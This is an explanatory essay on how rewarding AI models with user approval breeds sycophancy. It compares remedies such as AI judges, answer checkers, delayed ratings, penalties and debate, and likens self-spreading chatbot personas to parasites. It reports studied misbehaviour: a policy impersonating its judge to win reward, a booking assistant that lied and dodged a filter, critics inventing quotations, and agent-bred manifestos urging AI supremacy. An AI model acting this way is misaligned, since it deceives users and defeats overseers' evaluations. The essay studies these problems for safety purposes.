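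Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture directly. The nearest evidence comes from *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to grade how far responses agreed with the user in three datasets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's dataset, crowdworkers playing the part of the user preferred the more agreeable response 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, but only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathers choices from annotators in five countries to study how values differ.

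These figures suggest that the labelling arrangements matter, but they don't isolate the effect of authorship, because the collections also differ in the claims users made, the models that answered and the instructions to annotators. The preference for agreement was often strong when the user was right. On valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. On false moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

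A proper test would ask people who hold a particular misconception to write prompts that express it. For each prompt, researchers would prepare a response that agrees and one that corrects the mistake, similar in length and tone. The prompt's writer would choose between them, as would independent raters, some of whom share the misconception. If writers chose agreement more often than raters with the same misconception, having written the prompt would itself affect the choice. If those two groups chose alike, and raters without the misconception chose agreement less often, the difference would be explained by people preferring responses that match their own beliefs. The researchers would then train two copies of the same model with the same optimisation pressure, one on the writers' choices and one on those of randomly chosen raters, and compare how often each repeats users' mistakes.

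Even a clear result might have modest practical effects. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models through training and measured sycophancy in three ways. In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was already at least 92% of its later score. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. However, models that had themselves been through preference training wrote a sizable part of the example answers used earlier in training, so raters may still have influenced the results indirectly.

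When an independent rater does the judging, the AI can learn to persuade that rater too. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had no stake in the answers they checked, but they still approved more wrong ones after the model was trained with RLHF. Independent raters are less tempted to defend their own beliefs, but independence doesn't help them spot invented facts.

### Judges that follow written principles

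A developer can instead write down principles and have an AI model judge responses by them. The AI judge did not write the prompt and has no behaviour of its own to defend, but it may still favour responses that agree with the user.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had three open models rank responses using the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, which discourages sycophancy. The researchers scored each response on 89 behaviours and worked out how much each behaviour contributed to the rankings. Although all three models used the same constitution, sycophancy raised a response's reward when Gemma 3 was the judge, made almost no difference with Qwen3, and lowered the reward with GPT-OSS.

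The wording of the principles can also encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on each set of instructions, and another on instructions favouring the opposite value. Models trained to show the values accepted claims that called for correction on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. The difference was small but went the same way for all 20 pairs. The researchers had chosen these values because they expected them to encourage agreement, and 20 randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

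Under strong optimisation pressure, the policy can also learn to influence the AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model, which did not change during training, decided whether each solution was correct. The policy's reward kept rising, but after a time its accuracy fell. It had learned to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained these comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The decline came sooner when the judge compared two solutions, as human raters often do.

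No user took part in that experiment, and the policy still learned to influence whoever supplied its reward. Removing the user from the judging therefore does not remove role merger in training, but it changes which weaknesses the policy can exploit for reward. Impersonating the judge would do little to please a person, and appealing to a person's wish to feel justified would not help with a judge that rewards only correct answers.

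Having someone else judge the answers may protect users from flattery aimed at their particular insecurities. But it can leave them with answers whose faults the judge cannot see. For example, the booking assistant Williams and colleagues trained got past an AI filter by talking users out of their trips.

### Rewards that need no approval

For some tasks, a program can check the result by comparing an answer with a known solution, running tests on code, or verifying each step of a formal proof. Charm and confidence don't affect the result of such a check, so the policy has no judgment to influence. When Kenton and colleagues replaced the AI judge with an answer checker, accuracy on new problems peaked at 77.3%, compared with 72.6% under the judge.

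The policy can still exploit whatever the checker doesn't test. It may reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning, or write a program that passes weak tests without working properly. Shapira and colleagues regard a checker that rewards agreement over correctness as wrongly specified, since a correct checker would distinguish the two. This makes the error easier to define than a bias in raters' preferences, but the developer still has to find it.

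Checking one thing also does not control the rest of a model's behaviour. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the OLMo 3 model sided with users' opinions in 81.8% of its answers after preference training and 93.5% after a final stage of training on verifiable rewards. The final stage added 11.7 points, far more than the 2.2 points added by preference training. In Tülu 3, the same kind of stage added only 1.5 points. The researchers did not establish the cause, but agreement may have accompanied something that the final stage rewarded.

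Most personal advice can't be checked against a list of correct answers. A checker can confirm that a train leaves at nine, but not that someone should take it to visit an estranged parent.

### Waiting for the consequences

Delaying the rating keeps the user as the judge but gives them better information. Suppose a flattering answer pleases a user by 1 today and harms them by 3 next week, while an honest answer scores 0 throughout. Flattery then scores 1 if the user rates it immediately, but 1 − 3 = −2 if they rate it after that week. If a model flatters 30% of the time before training, then under the idealised theory of RLHF with β = 1, immediate ratings would raise this to 54% and delayed ratings would cut it to 5%.

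This works only if users notice the bad outcome and trace it to the answer. Suppose a share *p* of them do, and the others still give a rating of 1. The average delayed reward is then 1 − 3*p*, which is positive whenever fewer than a third of users make the connection. If the model keeps talking to the user during that week, it can influence how they explain a bad outcome. The model is now rewarded according to the user's later judgment, which is better informed but not independent of the model.

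Waiting to see how advice turns out is slow, and it is hard to justify giving people bad advice so that they can rate it. Liang and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the customers and the consequences. In their main experiment, each customer asked a chatbot about products with a certain feature, such as televisions with 8K resolution, and gave the delayed rating after learning whether the purchase had that feature.

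They argue for simulation because the predicted outcome need not depend on what the chatbot said about the product. An ordinary rater has to imagine how the purchase will turn out, so the chatbot gains by making the rater too optimistic. If the simulator works from the product's actual features and the customer's choice, exaggeration cannot improve the predicted outcome. The simulator can make mistakes, but the chatbot cannot benefit from causing them as long as the simulator doesn't use the chatbot's claims as evidence.

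The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who chose products using the chatbots' prewritten answers. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The researchers scored each outcome −1 if the product failed the requirement, 0 if the participant bought nothing, and up to 1 if the product was suitable, with 1 for the lowest price.

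| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. But simulation was well suited to this case, because a product either has the feature or lacks it. Simulating how a harsh letter would affect a friendship would require guesswork, and the simulator's biases would then affect the reward. Training on delayed ratings for shopping advice also did little to reduce sycophancy elsewhere. On a separate test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the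 version trained on delayed ratings 0.667.

### Charging for agreement

A developer can also keep the existing raters and subtract points from answers that agree with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest correction that stops RLHF from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. They prove that exactly one policy meets this condition while staying as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the result of ordinary RLHF. A developer would obtain it by subtracting the following penalty from the reward of each agreeing response:

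λ = (1/β) × log(M₁ / M₀)

M₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and M₀ is the same average over its corrections. If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero, because training would reduce agreement even without one. In the earlier example where every agreeing answer earned 1 more than every correction, λ is 1 at any β, and agreement stays at 30%. The penalty keeps training from amplifying sycophancy but doesn't remove the sycophancy the model already had.

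Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would be impractical at scale, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that works on average. They did not train a model with either version. They point out that the method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which people often express through hints or selective emphasis. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, or the penalty would discourage a model from agreeing with users who are right.

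Gaebler and colleagues tested a related penalty. To detect sycophancy, they removed the user's opinion from a prompt, generated new responses, and had a model judge whether the original answer differed in substance from the new ones. Agreement therefore didn't count as sycophancy if the model would have praised the poem anyway. They subtracted points for sycophancy, picked the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and trained the three models to imitate those responses.

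As the penalty increased, all three models became less likely to rate a text higher merely because the user liked it. This also happened with arguments, although training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. The user's opinion still had some effect on the ratings, partly because the detector made errors. The policy had little opportunity to exploit those errors because it learned from a fixed set of responses. Reinforcement learning would optimise the policy against the detector, so the policy could learn forms of flattery that the detector misses.

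### Setting persuaders against each other

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, so the judge does not have to find every error alone. Debate does not try to make the models less persuasive.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. A tool marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the text. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, whom the researchers assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

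| Share of questions judged correctly | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and selecting the one most likely to convince a judge. AI judges became less accurate when a single adviser became more persuasive, but more accurate when both debaters did. In debates, the extra persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more than the side with the wrong one. An ordinary chatbot is like the single adviser, because the user hears one case and nobody has a reason to attack it.

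The result depends on evidence the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. Many disputes have no single text to quote from.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can overcome what judges already believe, which bears on self-agreement. They recruited 507 people across their experiments, used ten scientific and technological topics, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, modestly better than chance. A single adviser made no clear difference, with accuracy at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

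Results for AI judges were mixed. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though chance could explain the fall. Developers therefore cannot assume that a debate format that helps human judges will also help the cheaper AI judges that might replace them.

Those experiments used debate to inform judges, not to train the debaters. Kenton and colleagues did train with it, by adding a critic to their mathematics experiment. The same model learned to play both solver and critic, and the critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap between the AI judge alone and the answer checker. Accuracy then stayed near that peak, and the judge remained about as good at recognising correct solutions. This stability matters more than the two-point gain in accuracy,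 because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

Critics also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials they won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Against a deliberately weakened judge, critics invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded them for rejections, and they ended up behaving like critics told to attack. Debate thus exposes the judge to manipulation by two models instead of one, and it protects the judge only while the models remain evenly matched.

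### What users know that other judges don't

Whether an answer is good depends partly on things only the user knows, such as what they are trying to achieve, whether they understood an explanation, and how they felt when they wrote. Outsiders have to infer these from the text, and often do so badly. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people said they had expressed in posts with the labels chosen by other people and by five language models. Agreement scores ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language models did better than the human annotators on most emotions, but neither group was a good substitute for the person who wrote the post.

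Giving an AI judge more information about the user might help it decide what suits them, but it might also bring back the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph description of a fictional user before that user's question and compared the answers of 14 models with and without it. The description raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A description of someone else made little difference. These models were answering questions rather than judging answers, so it is untested whether a description of the user would bias a judge the same way.

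Taking judgment away from users also gives more power to whoever chooses the replacement. Somebody has to write the principles, select the raters, or decide which outcomes count and when to measure them. Gaebler and colleagues note that an explicit list of rewards makes such choices visible but does not settle whose values should guide them. A judge with conventional views might treat support for an unusual career as sycophancy, even if the user had considered that career for years. Users who disagreed with the verdict could do little to correct it except complain or leave.

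A developer could ask users whether an answer was clear and met their needs, and leave factual claims to checkers or independent raters. The result would still depend on how much weight each judgment received, as it did in OpenAI's April update. Users' ratings could also still reward false answers, because someone who has just received a pleasing falsehood may sincerely report that it was clear and exactly what they needed.

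## Is influence over one's own judge more dangerous than a parasite's influence over its host?

When the person an AI influences also rewards it, the reward for influence comes faster and some of the harm is hidden. But having both roles also gives people ways to stop the influence, which a rat infected with a parasite doesn't have.

### Fast rewards and hidden errors

Suppose that a fifth of *Toxoplasma*'s spread goes through cats, and that an infected rat's loss of fear doubles the chance that a cat eats it. The parasite's total spread rises by only 20%, because the other four-fifths stays the same. A misleading answer, by contrast, gets its approval directly from the person it influences, so doubling its chance of convincing that person doubles its approvals.

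Approval can also fail to reach the model. In standard RLHF, a trick that worked on the rater gets no further reward if the reward model doesn't learn to favor it. The argument is therefore strongest where users' reactions feed almost directly into training, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

A more serious problem is that developers also use ratings to judge how good a model is. When ratings rise, they may well conclude that the model's answers have improved, whereas a biologist who finds more infected cats doesn't conclude that the local rats are healthier.

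Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, and raters accept all the correct answers. They also accept 30% of the wrong answers at first, and 60% after training makes the wrong answers more convincing.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all accepted | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Approval | 72% | 84% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 17% | 29% |

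Approval rises from 72% to 84% with no gain in accuracy. A model that really improved, getting 77% of answers right, would also reach 84% if raters still accepted only 30% of wrong answers. Someone who sees only the approval rate can't tell these cases apart. Once raters accept 60% of wrong answers, accuracy could fall to 30% before approval dropped back to 72%.

The best reply is that a developer can have experts check the answers. If they examined 200 accepted answers from before training and 200 from after it, they should find about 33 errors in the first set and 57 in the second, a difference large enough to notice. But this works only if the experts can recognise errors that the raters missed. Given enough time, they can do so for a tax question or a computer program, but there may be no expert who can settle whether someone should forgive a friend.

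### Different behaviour for different people

*Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies parasite biology to chatbots, contrasts generalist parasites with specialists. Generalists such as cuckoos exploit many kinds of host and adjust their strategy to the target, while specialists exploit few and evolve quickly as those hosts evolve defences. A language model can avoid some of this trade-off because a single policy can learn different behaviour for different users. Williams and colleagues found this in an experiment where only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful advice.

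When an AI gives harmful replies only to the few users who welcome them, those users lose the protection that most users' low ratings would otherwise provide. Warnings also become less convincing, because a user who has only received sensible advice has little reason to believe someone who describes a reckless chatbot.

Telling users apart can also be useful, because it lets a model give blunt criticism to a writer who wants it and more explanation to a beginner. *Persona Parasitology* suggests that developers might do more good by adjusting a model's memory and its willingness to adopt user-defined characters than by suppressing particular characters. Less memory would give the model fewer cues for telling users apart, but users would lose some of the helpful adaptation. Their messages would also still reveal a good deal about them.

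### Limits that parasites don't face

Biologists expect the harm a parasite does to depend partly on how it spreads. *Toxoplasma*, for example, can benefit from its host's death. *Persona Parasitology* summarises the usual pattern. A parasite that passes between hosts in close contact needs its current host alive and active, so selection tends to limit the damage. One that leaves infectious material in the environment can keep spreading after its host has died.

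A model that learns from ratings is closer to a parasite that needs a living host, because a user who is hospitalized gives no ratings and one who notices the harm in time can give a bad one. But this discourages only harm that users notice before rating and blame on the model, which is why some researchers delay the rating. Ratings do not discourage influence that keeps people devoted while slowly damaging them. The essay describes one such outcome, a persona that gets as much dedication as possible from its user while leaving them just able to function.

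Companies can also respond faster than a parasite's hosts. Rats need many generations to evolve a defence, whereas OpenAI took about 24 hours to replace the flattering version of GPT-4o after deciding to act. But a company first has to look for the problem and be willing to fix it. On 15 April 2025, ten days before it finished releasing that version, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the severe risks it tracks. According to SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi*, the company's reason was that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm.

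Users may also resist the fix, as they did when they campaigned to keep GPT-4o. The campaign included a protest outside OpenAI's offices, according to Phonandroid's *ChatGPT a créé une nouvelle religion qui a déjà des adeptes*. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" described getting many messages asking for the model's return that GPT-4o had clearly written. This shows that a model can help its users oppose a change its developer wants to make, but not that GPT-4o was trying to save itself, since people use chatbots to write all kinds of letters.

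Finally, a chatbot doesn't reproduce. A successful parasite produces offspring that nobody can recall, whereas a flattering answer changes the parameters of one model, and the company decides whether anyone uses that model. However, the company can spread the model far faster than a parasite could spread. An infection that starts in one host must double 30 times to pass 800 million hosts, roughly the number of people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. A model update can reach that many people within days. The company can withdraw the update just as quickly, unless it has released the parameters for anyone to download.

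For a single victim, a parasite that needs its host to die is clearly worse than a chatbot rewarded for bringing its user back. But a chatbot whose users also reward it is more likely to cause moderate harm to a great many people at once, while their ratings make the harm look like an improvement. How long the harm lasts depends mostly on whether the developer measures anything besides approval.

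### Personas that users pass on

Some AI characters seem to spread from person to person. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read through hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts. She found that from about April 2025, many users reported that their chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had "awakened" as a persona with its own name. The personas wrote about consciousness, recursion and a mystical Spiral. Users began posting long texts on the personas' behalf and gradually stopped posting about their earlier interests.

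Users passed these personas on in two main forms. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. A "spore" is a longer record of a particular persona that lets a user recreate it in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of this kind. CivAI, which published Lopez's later account, reports that about 30% of cases led to a project such as a website, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), Lopez estimates that there were about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, but the number is uncertain.

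Most of these users were not psychotic, and Lopez thought many cases were benign. She calls a persona parasitic only if it harms its user, and she judged that most did, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs.

The comparison with parasites fits better here than it does for ordinary training. A persona that persuades its user to post a seed can appear in a stranger's conversation even if the first user never gives a high rating and no company updates a model. The persona influences the current user, but its spread depends on the next user or the next model, just as *Toxoplasma* depends on the cat.

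*Persona Parasitology* argues that what reproduces is a pattern of ideas and text, which can exist in both people and models, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind, or sincerely distressed about the end of a conversation, and still belong to a pattern that spreads by exploiting people.

The essay also predicts how harmful different personas will become:

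| How the pattern spreads | Does it need a healthy user? |
|---|---|
| A long private relationship | Yes, because the user has to keep coming back |
| Posts that recruit other people | Only for long enough to post, though an obviously unwell person recruits less well |
| Text that later models train on | No, once the user has uploaded the text |
| Messages between AIs | No, if people no longer carry the messages |

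If selection is at work, these routes should produce increasingly distinct kinds of persona. The essay says that continued uniformity in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection. Reports from August and September 2026 still describe one pattern, with the same Spiral and the same appeals for AI rights. This is some evidence against the parasite reading, but the reporters were not looking for separate strains, and the essay allows that differentiation may take longer if few people are involved.

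### Is anything being inherited?

Spread alone does not meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. New personas would also have to inherit the features that helped earlier ones spread, and nobody has shown this for the Spiral personas.

The main difficulty with comparing these personas to parasites is that they can arise without a parent persona. CivAI reports that the behaviour usually appeared spontaneously, and that GPT-4o produced it without a seed and with little encouragement. Lopez also induced something similar in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data, as TechRepublic points out, end in August 2024, before the wave began. Two personas may therefore resemble each other because their models learned from similar text, not because one descends from the other.

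Transmission between people also looks weak. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that many of the accounts drew little or no response. Posts fell sharply after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A biological parasite would also decline if its main host disappeared, so the fall doesn't rule out the comparison. But users had already carried personas to Gemini, Claude and other models, and those personas did not start a second wave of similar size. About half of the accounts Lopez first recorded were still active in August 2026, which suggests that the personas kept existing users better than they gained new ones.

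*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence that one AI can inherit ideas from another, though only in a laboratory. The researchers gave an AI agent a text promoting an action or a belief and told the agent to spread it. The agent exchanged messages with a second agent, which could save what it learned to its own files. The researchers then erased the conversation and introduced the second agent to a third, and so on, for up to ten steps in some tests.

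Some texts spread at a nearly constant rate. When a text asked agents to perform an action, agents that had saved it in the file containing their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it elsewhere. If *p* is the chance of passing on a text in a meeting, the text tends to keep spreading when each carrier meets more than 1/*p* new agents. At 55%, two meetings are enough. An account with no readers can't reach this threshold.

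The texts also changed as agents copied them. One message about the rights and moral standing of AIs gradually lost its position on rights and became a promise among "minds" to take one another seriously. The successful texts often included an instruction to copy them word for word, which helped prevent such changes. In longer runs, the researchers found some evidence that texts adapted under selection.

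But this was closer to artificial selection than to natural selection. The researchers had a language model rewrite the texts, scored how well each version spread, and used the best ones to produce the next versions. The same method failed to produce a successful text for a simulated social network, where other posts diluted the message and agents were more suspicious. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-spreading messages but no evidence that any were very successful. In their own experiments, adding a short warning about such messages to an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune.

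The researchers' evolved texts also shared many themes with the Spiral personas, including consciousness, persistence and resonance. To see whether selection had produced these themes, the researchers compared the evolved texts with new ones that a language model had written from the same instructions. Consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of the new texts and 99% of the evolved ones, while resonance appeared in 29% of the new texts and 22% of the evolved ones. The themes therefore came largely from the model's associations, so a shared vocabulary is weak evidence that texts have a common ancestor. The themes may still help texts spread, since removing them made the texts spread less well on average.

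Personas could also be inherited more slowly, through training data. Many users who publish Spiral manifestos say they want future models to learn from them. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) provides material for studying this process in an older persona, Sydney, which Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Twelve models wrote 4,536 fables, some with no special instructions, some with Sydney's original instructions, and some with a prompt that relied on what the models had learned about Sydney in training. These fables can help show whether a persona survives in later models. Showing that selection shaped the persona would require evidence that some versions survived better than others because of how they differed.

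A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* offers a simpler explanation based on role merger. Vaguely spiritual text is common in training data, and some people respond to it enthusiastically. Training on approval could teach a model to produce such text whenever a conversation drifts that way, and perhaps to steer receptive users towards it. Seeds and messages between AIs would then be incidental. The end of GPT-4o would explain the decline, because the habit would have been part of the model rather than a text that users could carry elsewhere.

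The timing only partly fits this explanation. Lopez dates the surge to the start of April 2025, several weeks before the update that OpenAI linked to users' ratings. The late-March version fits the date better, but OpenAI has not said how much ratings contributed to it.

Another commenter, on Lopez's article, objected to the word "parasite" altogether. The commenter argued that people who believe a persona can suffer may spread its messages for the same reason they would help a person in trouble. This would be misguided altruism, and their beliefs would explain their behaviour better than infection. Lopez replied that a parasite with a willing host is still a parasite, and that the personas had also encouraged their users' sense of self-importance. The two explanations are compatible, since a persona may spread because it appeals to people's kindness. But predicting which personas people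 will pass on requires considering why they respond to them.

### What changes if the AI has goals?

A model can learn to influence its raters without wanting anything, just as a parasite can evolve to influence its host. Lopez thinks the Spiral personas are more likely to be "emergent" parasites, patterns that happen to perpetuate themselves, than "agentic" ones that deliberately pursue their own aims.

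Goals matter most when circumstances change. A deployed model is used by people unlike its raters, in situations its training did not include. Whether its influence extends to these users depends on what it learned from the ratings.

The AI may have learned habits such as praising poems or backing down when challenged. These habits would work on people who resemble the raters and should work less well on others. The text viruses that Papadopoulos and colleagues bred were often limited in a similar way. Those bred in a team where the first agent could message everyone mostly failed when the first agent could message only one teammate, who then had to persuade the rest.

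A habit can also look like a goal. In another experiment, the researchers gave two models a passion, such as a love of books, and a tool for messaging other agents. They then strengthened a pattern of internal activity linked to the mystical themes. Both models contacted other agents much more often, although nobody had told them to spread anything. This could reflect a simple association between the themes and sharing. The researchers caution that the pattern may also have captured explicit appeals to spread, because the texts they compared to find it could differ in how strongly they made such appeals.

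On the other view, training on many different people teaches a more general skill, such as working out what the listener will approve of and saying it. That skill would carry over to strangers, new subjects and perhaps a new judge. A capable model with an aim of its own could also find tactics that no rater had rewarded. One commenter on *Persona Parasitology* argues that a general reasoner could choose parasitism whenever it was useful, even if it had never been selected for it.

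There is some evidence for generalisation. The policy that Williams and colleagues trained to recommend risky actions also lied about bookings, which it had never practised. *Mind Viruses* illustrates what an explicit goal can add. The researchers gave one agent the goal of AI supremacy and let it message a team of coding agents. Converted teammates wrote programs to copy their manifesto into other files and discussed purging those who had not joined. But the goal came from text that researchers had bred for this purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that training on approval would create such a goal. A general skill at predicting approval is not itself a goal, since a model could use the same skill to explain something clearly.

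A developer might try to correct a flattering model with new ratings that penalise flattery. These should weaken a habit of flattering, at least in situations like those the ratings cover. But a model that had learned to work out what its judges want might instead learn what the new judges want, and continue to mislead people wherever the judges don't look.

Ruling out bad intentions would not be enough either. *Persona Parasitology* points out that even if developers learned to detect and remove malicious personas, selection could still favour sincere ones whose beliefs happened to make them spread. Ratings could likewise favour a model that internally represents its flattery as kindness. Such a model would pass a test for deceptive intent but still leave its users with the same false beliefs as a deliberately deceptive one.
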